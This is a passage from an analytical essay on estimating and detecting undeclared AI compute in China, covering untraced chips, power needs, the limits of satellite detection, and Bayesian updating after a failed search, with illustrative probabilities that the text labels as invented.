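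Chips usually go untraced for ordinary reasons. For example, a university or small cloud company may never have published what it bought. Smuggled chips probably account for part of the remainder too, because Epoch AI's figure for China excludes them. Even when analysts know who owns the chips, they may not know where they are. They know that Huawei owns many Ascends, but not which buildings those are in.

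A million H100e could not easily be in one place either. They would need 2.1 gigawatts at Horinger's efficiency, more than twice the power of Colossus 2, and about 840 megawatts even with the newer Nvidia chips that Colossus 2 uses. To keep every site below 10 megawatts, where satellite searches start to fail, an owner would need more than 200 sites filled with Ascends or about 85 with the Nvidia chips. Small sites are hard to single out because there are so many of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Still, chips scattered among hundreds of unrelated owners can't train one large model until somebody gains control of them and connects them. A single concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e is the more realistic worry.

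### What a failed search changes

Since subtraction can't reveal a site of that size, analysts have to search for it. As with the Soviet missile sites, finding nothing is reassuring only if the search was likely to succeed. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 percent probability that China has an undeclared site of 100,000 H100e. The same formula then gives these results:

| Type of site | Chance of finding it | Probability after a failed search |
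|---|---|---|
| Built in the open | 90% | 4% |
| Carefully concealed | 40% | 20% |

The starting probability and both detection rates are invented. Nobody has measured how well a search of China would work, and the public effort so far probably has a low detection rate. Epoch AI's three sites are 6 percent of the ministry's 52 large facilities, and a detection rate of 6 percent would lower the probability only from 30 to 29 percent. The rate should be higher for the biggest sites, since Epoch AI looks for those first.

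An analyst also doesn't know whether the owner would hide the site. If concealed and unconcealed sites were equally likely before the search, the failed search would leave a 13 percent probability that a site exists, and an 86 percent chance that any existing site is concealed. Repeating the satellite search would then add little, because whatever hid the building the first time would probably hide it again. A tip from an electrician or a record of the power supply would be more useful, because a roof that hides the cooling equipment wouldn't hide either of those.
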